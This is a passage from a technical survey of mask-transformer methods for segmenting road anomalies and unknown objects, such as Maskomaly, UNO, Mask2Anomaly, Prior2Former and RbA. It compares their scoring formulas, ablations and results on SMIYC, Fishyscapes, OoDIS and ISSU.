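| Middle of the road | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
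| Middle of the road, with a stray void mask | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Unknown object, in no mask | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Unknown object, in the void mask | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Unknown object, claimed as a car | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Unknown object, claimed as a car and in the void mask | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Rejection alone gives the object in the last row nearly the same score as the road, but acceptance through the void mask raises it to 0.41. The risk, shown in the second row, is that a void mask that extends onto the road raises the score there almost as much, so the method depends on choosing queries whose masks rarely do this.

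An unmatched query gets no mask loss, so it is not obvious why such queries exist. They may have learned their masks earlier in training, when they still had targets. Ackermann and Sakaridis found masks with an IoU above 40% in networks with four different backbones (ResNet-101 and three sizes of Swin), and concluded that networks with enough capacity learn such masks without seeing anomalies. But the validation set has only ten images, and a query whose mask always covers the middle of the road would overlap with a few large objects there, whatever they were. An IoU above 40% is harder to explain this way than one just above the 25% cut-off.

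The ablation shows how much each part contributes:

| Components | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | SMIYC anomaly track AP | SMIYC anomaly track FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 46.0 | 26.3 | – | – |
| Rejection with border rule | 45.5 | 15.7 | 58.4 | 23.4 |
| Both | 63.2 | 14.8 | – | – |
| Both, with ground queries | 70.9 | 11.9 | 93.4 | 6.9 |

Acceptance and rejection have almost the same AP on their own, but combining them adds more than 17 points, so their errors must differ a good deal.

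The "ground queries" in the last row respond to ground surfaces that the Cityscapes labels treat ambiguously. Ackermann and Sakaridis add them by hand to the known-class queries used for rejection. Adding them should have little direct effect under the published formula. A query needs adding by hand only if its most probable class is void or all its class probabilities are below 0.3. Its best known class therefore gets at most 0.5, so its mask by itself cannot lower the rejection score below 0.5. The border rule, however, caps the score at 0.001 wherever two masks in the set overlap. If the code follows the published algorithm, most of the improvement probably comes from patches of ground where a ground query's mask overlaps with a faint road mask.

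### Whether Maskomaly is zero-shot

Ackermann and Sakaridis used the SMIYC validation images to choose Maskomaly's anomaly queries by their overlap with labelled anomalies, and its ground queries by their overlap with street predictions. The method is therefore "zero-shot", as the paper's title calls it, only in the sense that no network weights change in response to an anomaly.

These choices account for Maskomaly's whole lead on the anomaly track. Without them, its AP drops from 93.4 to 58.4, well below the unsupervised versions of EAM (76.3) and RbA (86.1). "Few-shot" would be a fairer label for Maskomaly. *Prior2Former* also lists it among the methods tuned on outlier data, and counts heuristics applied after training as a use of such data.

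Ten images are far less data than the thousands of pasted objects in outlier supervision, but they are more like the test images because they show real anomalies in real scenes and come from the same benchmark. On Fishyscapes Static, which looks quite different, Maskomaly has an AP of 69.5 and an FPR95 of 14.4, while EAM without outlier data has 87.3 and 2.1. The choice of queries does seem to carry over to StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes. Maskomaly reached an AP of 23.5 there, and the best other method compared without outlier data reached 19.7, even though most of those methods had trained on StreetHazards and Maskomaly had not.

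The results also depend on how many queries A contains. When Ackermann and Sakaridis ranked the queries by IoU and kept only the best one, AP on Road Anomaly was 80.8, compared with 70.9 at the standard cut-off. They describe the method as robust to this number, but this 9.9-point difference is larger than the gap between most scoring formulas. The 80.8 is also not a fair test result, because they needed the Road Anomaly labels to learn that one query was best.

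### A separate class for outliers

Maskomaly has to select queries because void can mark either an object outside the known classes or a query with no region to segment. *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2024) introduces UNO, a method that separates these two cases during training by giving each query K + 2 outputs: the K known classes, an outlier class and void.

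Reusing the void class for outliers would fail because most queries are trained to predict void even in ordinary images, and their masks can lie anywhere. If a high void probability were treated as a sign of an anomaly, each of these surplus masks that fell on the road would cause a false alarm. Surplus queries are not trained to predict the separate outlier class, so a query should predict it only when its mask covers something that resembles a training outlier.

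For training, Delić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into street images, as in the supervised version of EAM. EAM labels these objects void, which only trains masks to exclude them. In UNO, each pasted object, such as a sofa, is a separate target with the class "outlier". The matching pairs the sofa with a query, and the mask loss trains that query to cover it. The road mask is still trained to exclude the sofa, so UNO keeps most of the effect of void labels and adds a mask that should cover the object.

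The anomaly score first rates each query and then spreads the ratings over the pixels with the masks:

UNO(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · (p_i(outlier) − max_k p_i(k)).

The second term in the brackets, summed over the masks, is the EAM score. Delić and colleagues call it uncertainty and the outlier probability negative objectness. If no query predicts "outlier", UNO reduces to EAM. Suppose an outlier query covers a boat with a mask value of 0.95, an outlier probability of 0.90 and at most 0.05 for any known class. It adds 0.95 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.81 to the score. Even if the car query also covers the boat and contributes −0.92, the total is −0.11, close to the score of a pixel that no query assigns to any class.

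### Outliers from a generative model

A network trained on sofas and lamps may learn to recognise furniture instead of unknown objects in general. Delić and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also train a version of UNO on patches generated by a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a generative network made of invertible steps, so it can compute the exact likelihood of an image and produce new images from random noise.

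The flow is trained with two losses. One maximises the likelihood of real patches of known content, so the samples resemble street scenes. The other favours samples that the classifier cannot assign to any class, by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the classifier's prediction for a sample and a uniform distribution over the K known classes. The two losses conflict, and the samples end up at the edge of the known data.

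If the classifier learned the outlier class while the flow was still training, it could put every generated sample into that class with full confidence while staying undecided among the K known classes. This would satisfy both objectives, and nothing would push the flow to produce varied or difficult samples. In an experiment with small photographs, the samples collapsed into a single cluster in the network's feature space. Delić and colleagues therefore first train the flow together with the classifier for the K known classes, then freeze the flow and train the classifier to recognise the flow's samples as outliers.

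The next table splits the UNO score into its two parts.

| Pasted material | Score | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K objects | Uncertainty | 66.2 | 8.0 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 72.1 | 1.5 |
| | Outlier class | 80.4 | 19.8 | 69.0 | 1.6 | 92.6 | 0.14 |
| | Sum | 88.5 | 7.4 | 81.8 | 1.3 | 98.0 | 0.04 |
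| Generated patches | Uncertainty | 70.4 | 9.4 | 71.9 | 8.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 |
| | Outlier class | 54.2 | 72.3 | 26.6 | 91.1 | 73.9 | 61.1 |
| | Sum | 82.4 | 9.2 | 74.5 | 6.9 | 96.9 | 0.1 |

The sum of the two scores is better than either score alone in every column. In example images, the uncertainty score produces false alarms at the borders between known classes, while the outlier-class score produces them on some known objects. The two rarely fail in the same place, so adding the scores ranks most false alarms lower.

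The outlier class is a poor detector on its own. Its FPR95 on Road Anomaly is 72.3 because it assigns almost no outlier probability to some real objects, as expected of a class trained only on synthetic patches. Adding it to uncertainty still raises AP there by 12 points, apparently because it detects many objects that uncertainty ranks too low.

Real objects help mainly through the outlier class. On Road Anomaly and Static, uncertainty alone has a lower AP after training on ADE20K objects than after training on generated patches, so the whole advantage of real objects on these two sets must come from the outlier class.

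UNO and the supervised EAM allow a fairly clean comparison of the two kinds of training because both use a Swin-L backbone, the same two street datasets and ADE20K objects. On Road Anomaly, EAM has an AP of 69.4 and UNO has 88.5, but UNO's uncertainty part alone has 66.2, close to EAM. On the Lost and Found validation images, the two methods are almost equal (81.5 and 81.8), and with generated patches EAM is ahead there, with 80.6 against 74.5. Positive evidence therefore helps most on the big, varied objects in web images, and much less on small obstacles.

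On the hidden test images, UNO is better than EAM throughout:

| Method and pasted material | Anomaly track AP | Anomaly track FPR95 | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | Lost and Found test AP | Lost and Found test FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM, ADE20K objects | 93.8 | 4.1 | 92.9 | 0.5 | 63.5 | 39.2 |
| UNO, ADE20K objects | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 | 74.8 | 2.7 |
| UNO, generated patches | 96.1 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 0.6 | 56.4 | 55.1 |

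On the anomaly track, UNO gets at most a tiny advantage from pasted objects that resemble the test objects. It scores 96.3 with ADE20K objects and 96.1 with patches that contain no foreign objects, although the track's many animals had made an unfair advantage seem likely. Real objects matter far more on the Lost and Found test, where FPR95 is 2.7 with them and 55.1 without. Delić and colleagues note that small anomalies make this test especially hard for mask-based methods.

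### From one anomaly map to separate objects

An anomaly map does not show how many objects it contains. Two deer standing side by side form one region, but a vehicle tracking them must detect if one starts to walk. In open-set panoptic segmentation, the network labels every known region and also separates the unknown objects from each other.

The usual measure is panoptic quality (PQ), the product of two factors:

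PQ = (mean IoU of the matched pairs) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

A predicted object matches a true object if their IoU exceeds 0.5. The first factor is segmentation quality and the second is recognition quality.

In their COCO experiment, Grcić and colleagues treated 20% of the object classes as void during training. To get objects from the anomaly map, they set a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels in a held-out validation image. They assigned each pixel above the threshold to the mask it belongs to most strongly, and kept every mask with more than 200 of these pixels. PQ on the unknown classes was 13.2 with EAM and 11.3 with AEM. EOPSN, an earlier method built on a per-pixel network, also had 11.3.

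*Mask2Anomaly* uses a longer procedure. It first computes a background map,

B(x) = 1 − max_i m_i(x) · max_k p_i(k),

where i runs over the masks of known classes. This is Maskomaly's rejection score without the border rule. The background contains both unknown objects and surfaces outside the known classes, so the method has to separate the two:

1. It divides the background into connected components.
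2. It computes the IoU of each component with every mask the network has produced.
3. If a component overlaps strongly with some mask, it computes the average entropy of that mask's class scores, once over the stuff classes and once over the thing classes.
4. It accepts the component as an unknown object if the stuff entropy is higher than the thing entropy.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its classes. *Mask2Anomaly* does not specify how the averages are computed, but the rule makes sense if stuff and things have separate distributions. Low thing entropy then means that one thing class stands out, as "horse" might for a zebra. An unlabelled patch of wall should not resemble any particular thing, so its thing entropy should be higher.

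The experiments hide the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of COCO's thing classes. The table lists PQ on the unknown classes.

| Method | 5% unknown | 10% unknown | 20% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOPSN | 23.1 | 17.9 | 11.3 |
| EAM | – | – | 13.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 24.3 | 19.7 | 14.6 |

Without the procedure for finding unknown objects, Mask2Anomaly's PQ at 20% falls from 14.6 to 9.1. But the procedure is sensitive to its settings. PQ falls to 10.9 if either the number of connected components is one instead of three or the component algorithm runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 500. EAM and EOPSN both score higher than 10.9, so careful tuning could explain Mask2Anomaly's lead over them.

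All of these values are low. Mask2Anomaly's recognition quality at 20% is 19.1, which means that if it predicted exactly as many unknown objects as there are, fewer than one in five predictions would match a real one. The predictions that do match a real object outline it well, with a mean IoU of 76.2%.

A pixel marked as unknown loses its known class, so false alarms reduce accuracy on the known classes. *Mask2Anomaly* measures this effect on StreetHazards with a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. The method's mean IoU on the known classes falls from 72.3 before the threshold is applied to 59.8 afterward, when false alarms and missed anomalies count as errors. DenseHybrid, a per-pixel method, drops from 63.0 to 45.8.

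### Prior2Former

*Prior2Former* does not use outlier data at all. It changes what a mask value means. In Mask2Former, a value of 0.5 can mean that a pixel lies on the border between two familiar regions, or that nothing in training resembled it. Prior2Former replaces the single value with two positive numbers, α for evidence that the pixel belongs to the mask and β for evidence against it. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The mask value is its mean,

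m(x) = α(x) / (α(x) + β(x)).

A border pixel might have α = β = 40 and an unfamiliar pixel α = β = 1.2. Both have a mask value of 0.5, but the total evidence is 80 for the border pixel and 2.4 for the unfamiliar one.

The network computes α and β the way Mask2Former computes a mask, except that each query produces two vectors instead of one. The network multiplies each vector with the pixel features, and a final function keeps α and β above 1. During training, 75% of the pixels sampled for the mask loss are those with the least total evidence. The dice loss applies to both the mask and its complement, because most pixels lie outside any given mask and β would otherwise dominate.

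The published evidence loss is the negative log of the Beta density at the label, which is 0 or 1. When α and β are both above 1, the density is zero at these two points and the loss is infinite, so the implementation must differ from the published formula, perhaps by moving the labels slightly inwards from 0 and 1.

To score a pixel, Prior2Former discards the void queries and picks the mask with the highest α. The anomaly score is

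U(x) = −m(x) · max_k p(k),

with the mask value and class probabilities of that query. This is again a rejection score. The choice of mask depends only on α, and the total evidence α + β does not appear in the formula as a separate term, so the border pixel and the unfamiliar pixel above get the same score if their queries are equally confident. *Prior2Former* does report false detections along the borders between regions. The new score is nevertheless much better than the ordinary one on the same network. On Lost and Found, AP rises from 61.2 to 66.6 and FPR95 falls from 88.4 to 16.8.

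Prior2Former then divides the pixels above a threshold into objects by clustering their features with DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough close neighbours and discards isolated ones. Pixels without a cluster go back to their known class. The clustering relies on pixel features that differ from one object to the next because the model was trained on separate known objects. Unlike the procedures for EAM and Mask2Anomaly, it does not require any query to have a mask on the unknown object.

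The threshold depends on the test set, although the paper calls the method "assumption-free". For Lost and Found, it is two standard deviations above the mean score of the training images. For the SMIYC sets, which show less familiar scenes, it is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. This choice is made without unknown objects but relies on knowledge of the test conditions. The threshold also causes many false alarms. On Cityscapes images without anomalies, turning on unknown-object detection lowers PQ from 59.4 to 45.3.

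*Prior2Former* also applies its clustering to other scores, using networks that have a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained without outlier data. The table lists PQ for the unknown objects in the original Lost and Found data.

| Score | Reduced image size | Full image size |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| EAM | 8.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 9.9 | 21.1 |
| Prior2Former | 11.2 | 22.1 |

In this comparison, image size affects the results more than the choice of method. Full-size images roughly double every result, while Prior2Former leads Mask2Anomaly by only about one point. EAM is ahead of RbA at both sizes. The RbA formula used here has a sigmoid instead of the tanh, but this should make little difference because sigmoid(L) = ½ + ½ tanh(L/2), so it ranks pixels as the original would with all class scores halved.

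*Prior2Former* uses a harder test on COCO than the one for EAM. It removes every training image that contains one of 16 rare classes, so these objects never appear in training, even as void. PQ on these classes is 10.7 for Prior2Former and 9.6 for U3HS, an earlier method that also works without outlier data. These values are not comparable with EAM's 13.2 because the EAM experiment hid different classes.

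### The OoDIS benchmark

*OoDIS* (2024) provides a shared benchmark for separating unknown road objects from one another. It adds a mask and a bounding box for each anomalous object to Fishyscapes Lost and Found and to both SMIYC tracks. Methods submit one mask per object with a confidence value. The metric is again called average precision, but it is computed over objects instead of pixels. For AP50, a detection is correct if its IoU with a true object exceeds 0.5. The main value is an average over this and stricter thresholds. The table lists the main value from the official evaluation, as reported in *Prior2Former*.

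| Method | Outside help | Lost and Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | Outlier data and a general segmentation model | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Outlier data | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Prior2Former | None | 5.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| U3HS | None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean is not the simple average of the three columns, so it apparently weights the sets differently. Prior2Former ranks first of the two methods that use no outlier data, ahead of U3HS. Prior2Former's mean AP50, the more lenient measure, is 8.9.

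A method can have a high pixel score and still separate objects poorly. On the anomaly track, Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 88.7 but an object AP of 4.8. Merging three cows into one region or splitting a horse in two doesn't lower the pixel score, and a small false alarm hardly affects it, but each counts as an error in the object score. Every method has its lowest object AP on this track, even though the objects are much larger than those on the obstacle track. Groups of animals may be one reason. Another may be that anomalies can appear anywhere in the image, which leaves more room for false detections.

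*UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) uses the uncertain regions of an anomaly map to guide a general segmentation model, which outlines the individual objects. The street segmenter only has to locate anomalies roughly, because the general model, trained on far more varied data, finds their boundaries. UGainS has nearly twice the mean AP of Mask2Anomaly.

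## Why these methods moved ahead on the benchmarks

### The lead on the SMIYC anomaly track

The table lists results on the hidden test images of the SMIYC anomaly track for methods trained with outlier supervision. Mean sIoU is high when predictions cover the true objects closely, and mean PPV is high when predicted regions contain few pixels of known classes.

| Method | Year | Masks | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
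|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | No | 49.1 | 40.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 | 14.5 |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | No | 78.0 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 24.1 | 31.1 |
| Maximized Entropy | 2021 | No | 85.5 | 15.0 | 49.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | Yes | 88.7 | 14.6 | 60.4 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| RbA | 2022 | Yes | 90.9 | 11.6 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| EAM | 2023 | Yes | 93.8 | 4.1 | 67.1 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| UNO | 2024 | Yes | 96.3 | 2.0 | – | – | – |

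Maximized Entropy, the per-pixel method with the highest AP, trains a network to spread its probability over all classes on COCO images. UNO's AP is 10.8 points higher, but Mask2Anomaly's is only 3.2 points higher. Component F1 rose far more, from a best per-pixel value of 31.1 to between 46.8 and 60.9 for Mask2Anomaly, RbA and EAM. FPR95 does not separate the two kinds of method as clearly, since DenseHybrid's 9.8 is better than the values for Mask2Anomaly and RbA.

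Much of the improvement in component F1 comes from more precise predictions. RbA and DenseHybrid cover the true objects about equally well, with a mean sIoU of 55.7 and 54.2, but RbA's mean PPV is more than twice as high. Using masks does not by itself guarantee a better component F1, since Rai and colleagues list a plain Mask2Former at 15.3 on the anomaly track, about half of DenseHybrid's score, and at 4.8 on the obstacle track.

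Without outlier supervision, the lead is less clear:

| Method | Masks | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Resynthesis | No | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.5 |
| ObsNet | No | 75.4 | 26.7 | 45.1 |
| EAM | Yes | 76.3 | 93.9 | – |
| RbA | Yes | 86.1 | 15.9 | 42.0 |
| cDNP | No | 88.9 | 11.4 | – |
| Maskomaly | Yes | 93.4 | 6.9 | 49.9 |
| UNO, generated patches | Yes | 96.1 | 2.3 | – |

ObsNet trains a second network to predict where the segmenter makes mistakes, and causes such mistakes by making small adversarial changes to the image. Its component F1 is 3.1 points higher than RbA's, although its AP is 10.7 points lower. cDNP, which compares image features with those of the training images, beats RbA on both pixel measures. Maskomaly is well ahead of both methods, but only because it uses labelled anomalies to select queries.

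On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, mask-based methods trained without real outliers never led. EAM has an AP of 9.4, compared with 62.2 for cDNP and 39.4 for NFlowJS, a per-pixel method trained on synthetic outliers. Even UNO with generated patches, at 56.4, is below cDNP.

Later papers report some results with different values or under different names. Nayal and colleagues report an AP of 90.9 for RbA on the anomaly track, but Ackermann and Sakaridis list RbA at AP 94.5, FPR95 4.6 and component F1 51.9. On Road Anomaly, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists it at 90.3 instead of the original 85.4. The higher values probably belong to a later, stronger model, though it is unclear how that model differs. In UNO's validation results, Delić and colleagues list what appear to be Mask2Anomaly's values under the name Maskomaly,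 including 69.4 on Lost and Found and 79.7 on Road Anomaly. This is almost certainly a labelling mistake, because Maskomaly does not train with pasted outliers.

### Standings in 2026

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten methods on both SMIYC tracks, using RbA's higher result. Anja Delić is also the first author of the UNO paper. Most of the newer methods build on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data. Among these models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn general image features without labels, and Segment Anything (SAM) outlines arbitrary objects.

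| Method | Approach | Anomaly track AP | Anomaly track FPR95 | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | Mask transformer | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| SAFe | Density of DINOv3 features, with regions from SAM3 | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| UEM | Likelihood ratio on DINOv2 features | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
| RbA | Mask transformer | 94.5 | 4.6 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| FlowCLAS | Density of DINOv2 features | 94.3 | 6.6 | 94.2 | 0.1 |
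| ULRE | Likelihood ratio on DINOv2 features | 94.2 | 5.8 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| SOTA | SAM refines another detector's scores | 93.9 | 7.9 | 91.9 | 0.1 |
| EAM | Mask transformer | 93.8 | 4.1 | 92.9 | 0.5 |
| VL4AD | Similarity between image and text features | 92.9 | 3.3 | 78.7 | 0.6 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 features alone | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |

UNO still leads the anomaly track, and SAFe leads the obstacle track with RbA close behind. All three use masks in some form, although SAFe scores each location separately before it gets masks from SAM3. UEM, which uses a likelihood ratio on DINOv2 features, is close to the leaders on both tracks. Nayal and Güney worked on both UEM and RbA.

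The anomaly track no longer separates the leading methods well. Nine of the ten are within 3.4 AP points of each other, and the track has only 100 images. Component F1 has more room to improve, but it does not always rise with AP. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes VL-Anomaly, which extends Mask2Anomaly. It raises AP on the anomaly track by 6.4 points, but component F1 only from 48.6 to 48.7.

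On the newer ISSU benchmark, the differences are much larger. ISSU has its own training images, so researchers can train a method on either those or Cityscapes and evaluate it on the same test scenes. The next table gives results from *SAFe* for ISSU's static subset after training on Cityscapes.

| Method | Road obstacles AP | Road obstacles FPR95 | Road anomalies AP | Road anomalies FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
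| EAM | 61.4 | 93.4 | 54.5 | 95.4 |
| UNO | 66.3 | 90.8 | 55.5 | 92.9 |
| RbA | 76.1 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| PixOOD | 92.3 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 73.7 |
| SAFe | 93.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 16.9 |

The mask transformers have the highest AP on road anomalies, but their FPR95 is very poor on both tasks. Much of the problem with obstacles comes from the change of scenery between training and test images. After training on ISSU's own images, RbA and SAFe both reach an AP of 95.8 on obstacles, and RbA's FPR95 is only 1.7. When trained on Cityscapes instead, SAFe keeps nearly all of that performance, while RbA loses almost 20 points of AP. UNO's FPR95 of 2.0 on SMIYC is therefore a poor guide to its false alarms on other roads.

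### Masks and backbones

The methods that moved ahead in 2022 and 2023 differed from their predecessors in their backbones as well as their masks. Ackermann and Sakaridis note that DenseHybrid, ObsNet and Maximized Entropy use the convolutional network WideResNet-38, while RbA and EAM use Swin transformers. To isolate the effect of masks, Grcić and colleagues removed Mask2Former's transformer decoder and had the rest of the network classify each pixel directly. The table compares this per-pixel version with the mask-based one, using two backbones and no outlier supervision. Lost and Found and Static are the Fishyscapes validation sets.

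| Backbone | Output | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Per pixel | 1.3 | 64.0 | 9.0 | 42.9 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Masks | 20.8 | 22.7 | 36.7 | 23.8 | 79.4 |
| Swin-L | Per pixel | 2.5 | 56.7 | 11.5 | 34.8 | 83.2 |
| Swin-L | Masks | 52.0 | 20.5 | 87.3 | 2.1 | 83.5 |

On Lost and Found, masks raise AP over the per-pixel version by 19.5 points with ResNet-50 and by 49.5 with Swin-L. The larger backbone adds only 1.2 points to the per-pixel version but 31.2 to the mask-based one. Most of its benefit therefore appears only in combination with masks, so the gain can't be split into fixed shares for the backbone and the masks. As in the MaskFormer experiments, accuracy on the known classes hardly changes.

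The 49.5-point gap still exaggerates how much masks help, because the per-pixel version is unusually weak on Lost and Found. Its best AP across the four scores that Grcić and colleagues tried was 4.1. Other per-pixel networks do much better on the same images without outlier supervision. Max logit reaches 14.6 on an older network, and standardised max logit reaches 36.6. GMMSeg, which models the features of each class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, has an AP of 50.0 and an FPR95 of 12.6. Its AP is only two points below EAM's, and its FPR95 is better.

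The comparison also changes more than the type of output, because removing the transformer decoder takes away the attention layers that collect information from the whole image. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of output on known classes, they kept the transformer decoder in their per-pixel network. Grcić and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on unknown objects, which would show how much of the gap comes from masks and how much from the decoder.

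On Road Anomaly, the per-pixel version with Swin-L is much stronger, with an AP of 49.3 and an FPR95 of 31.0. EAM reaches an AP of 66.7 and an FPR95 of 13.4. Max logit on an older per-pixel network with ResNet-101 has an AP of only 19.0, so moving to the newer per-pixel network adds about 30 points, and masks add another 17. The larger objects in Road Anomaly may be easier for a per-pixel network to separate if its features are good enough.

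The number of queries matters too:

| Measure | 19 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found AP | 33.5 | 47.9 | 52.0 |
| Lost and Found FPR95 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 20.5 |
| Static AP | 72.5 | 69.7 | 87.3 |
| Static FPR95 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Cityscapes mIoU | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.5 |

Even with one query per class (19 in total), EAM's AP on Lost and Found is 31 points higher than that of the per-pixel version. Increasing the number of queries from 19 to 100 adds another 18.5 points. Grcić and colleagues conclude that many masks make the network more resilient to outliers, but adding queries doesn't improve every result. FPR95 on Lost and Found is best with 19 queries, and AP on Static drops slightly between 19 and 50. One possible reason for the overall gain is that when each query has less to cover, it can specialise in one class and reject everything else more reliably.

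### RbA with other backbones

Nayal and colleagues trained the RbA network with each of five backbones. Each cell lists the results before and after fine-tuning with pasted objects, in that order.

| Backbone | Type | Road Anomaly AP | Lost and Found AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | Convolutional | 21.6 / 52.0 | 24.8 / 44.6 | 90.0 / 43.8 | 76.3 / 13.4 |
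| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 38.1 / 61.9 | 30.1 / 47.1 | 82.7 / 37.2 | 26.3 / 12.7 |
| MViT | Transformer | 57.2 / 73.1 | 47.8 / 63.7 | 85.8 / 24.9 | 59.8 / 6.2 |
| MixT | Transformer | 65.7 / 78.1 | 40.3 / 51.3 | 24.6 / 12.4 | 23.0 / 17.1 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 78.5 / 85.4 | 61.0 / 70.8 | 11.8 / 6.9 | 10.6 / 6.3 |

Before fine-tuning, replacing WideResNet-38 with Swin-B raises AP on Road Anomaly by 57 points, far more than any change of scoring formula. All three transformers have higher AP than both convolutional networks on both datasets. Outlier supervision partly compensates for a weak backbone, adding 30 points with WideResNet-38 but only 7 with Swin-B.

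These results also allow a rough comparison with older methods on the same type of backbone. PEBAL, a per-pixel method that uses WideResNet-38, has an AP of 44.4 and an FPR95 of 38.0 on Road Anomaly, and 64.4 and 6.6 on Lost and Found. With WideResNet-38 and outlier supervision, RbA has a higher AP on Road Anomaly, but PEBAL is better on the other three measures and leads by nearly 20 points in AP on Lost and Found. RbA fine-tunes only a tiny part of its network, which may put it at a disadvantage, but using masks was clearly not enough by itself to beat the best per-pixel training.

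Maximized Entropy may be even closer to Mask2Anomaly on Road Anomaly. Ackermann and Sakaridis list it at AP 79.7 and FPR95 19.3, the same AP as Mask2Anomaly, while Rai and colleagues list it at AP 48.9 and FPR95 31.8. The higher AP fits better with Maximized Entropy's 85.5 on the anomaly track, which includes about half of Road Anomaly's images.

Maximized Entropy's scores are harder to use at a fixed threshold than Maskomaly's, though. By Ackermann and Sakaridis's maximal detection margin, F1 stays above 60% over a range covering 25.2% of all thresholds for Maximized Entropy and 67.1% for Maskomaly, although Maskomaly's AP on the same images is 8.8 points lower. Some of this difference may only reflect the scale of the scores, because stretching them with an increasing function can lengthen the range without changing which pixels are detected at the corresponding threshold.

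### Older losses on a mask transformer

Nayal and colleagues also moved PEBAL and DenseHybrid to their Mask2Former with Swin-B. PEBAL's AP on Road Anomaly rose from 44.4 to 79.0, and its FPR95 fell from 38.0 to 7.2. The same network had an AP of 77.3 with max logit and no outlier supervision, so PEBAL's training added only 1.7 points. It had a larger effect on FPR95, which it reduced from 16.9 to 7.2.

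Switching to Mask2Former did not help on Lost and Found. PEBAL's AP fell from 64.4 to 62.7, and its FPR95 rose from 6.6 to 25.6. DenseHybrid scored 36.9 on Mask2Former, compared with the 63.8 that Grcić and colleagues list for the original. Mask2Former therefore helped with large objects in unfamiliar scenes but not with small obstacles in familiar ones. The PEBAL and DenseHybrid training losses may suit a mask transformer poorly, as their effect on mIoU also suggests, and this may have cancelled some of the benefit.

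PEBAL received masks and a stronger backbone at the same time, so their contributions to its rise on Road Anomaly cannot be separated. The stronger backbone seems to have been essential, since even RbA's own training reached only 52.0 with WideResNet-38.

### Whether a plain Mask2Former works

Rai and colleagues found that a plain Mask2Former detects unknown objects poorly, but both Grcić and colleagues and Nayal and colleagues found it a strong baseline. The table gives results on the Lost and Found validation images for networks trained without outlier supervision. Nayal and colleagues' networks have one decoder layer instead of nine.

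| Source | Backbone | Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1 − max L | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| | ResNet-101 | 1 − max L | 9.1 | 45.8 |
| | Swin-T | 1 − max L | 24.5 | 38.0 |
| | Swin-S | 1 − max L | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| Grcić and colleagues | ResNet-50 | EAM | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| | ConvNeXt-L | EAM | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| | Swin-L | AEM | 51.2 | 28.0 |
| Nayal and colleagues | ResNet-101 | RbA | 30.1 | 26.3 |
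| | Swin-B | Max logit | 58.5 | 22.1 |

The backbone explains most of the disagreement. Rai and colleagues based their conclusion on ResNet-50, but their results improve steadily with Swin-T and Swin-S. The number of parameters is not the main reason, since the network with Swin-T has 42 million trainable parameters, slightly fewer than the 44 million with ResNet-50, yet its AP is more than twice as high. ConvNeXt-L, a large and modern convolutional network, also performs much worse than Swin-L in the experiments of Grcić and colleagues, although its mIoU on Cityscapes is only 0.9 points lower.

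The training set-up probably explains part of the remaining difference. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, Grcić and colleagues got twice the AP of Rai and colleagues. Grcić and colleagues used EAM, but the choice between EAM and AEM changed AP by less than one point on their larger network. Rai and colleagues trained on smaller image crops, which may make small obstacles harder to separate from the road.

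Mask2Anomaly shows that a mask-based method can lead without a transformer backbone. With ResNet-50, it beat Maximized Entropy by 3.2 points of AP on the anomaly track and by 19.9 points of component F1. It needed outlier supervision, global masked attention and the refinement mask to achieve these results.

### More street images

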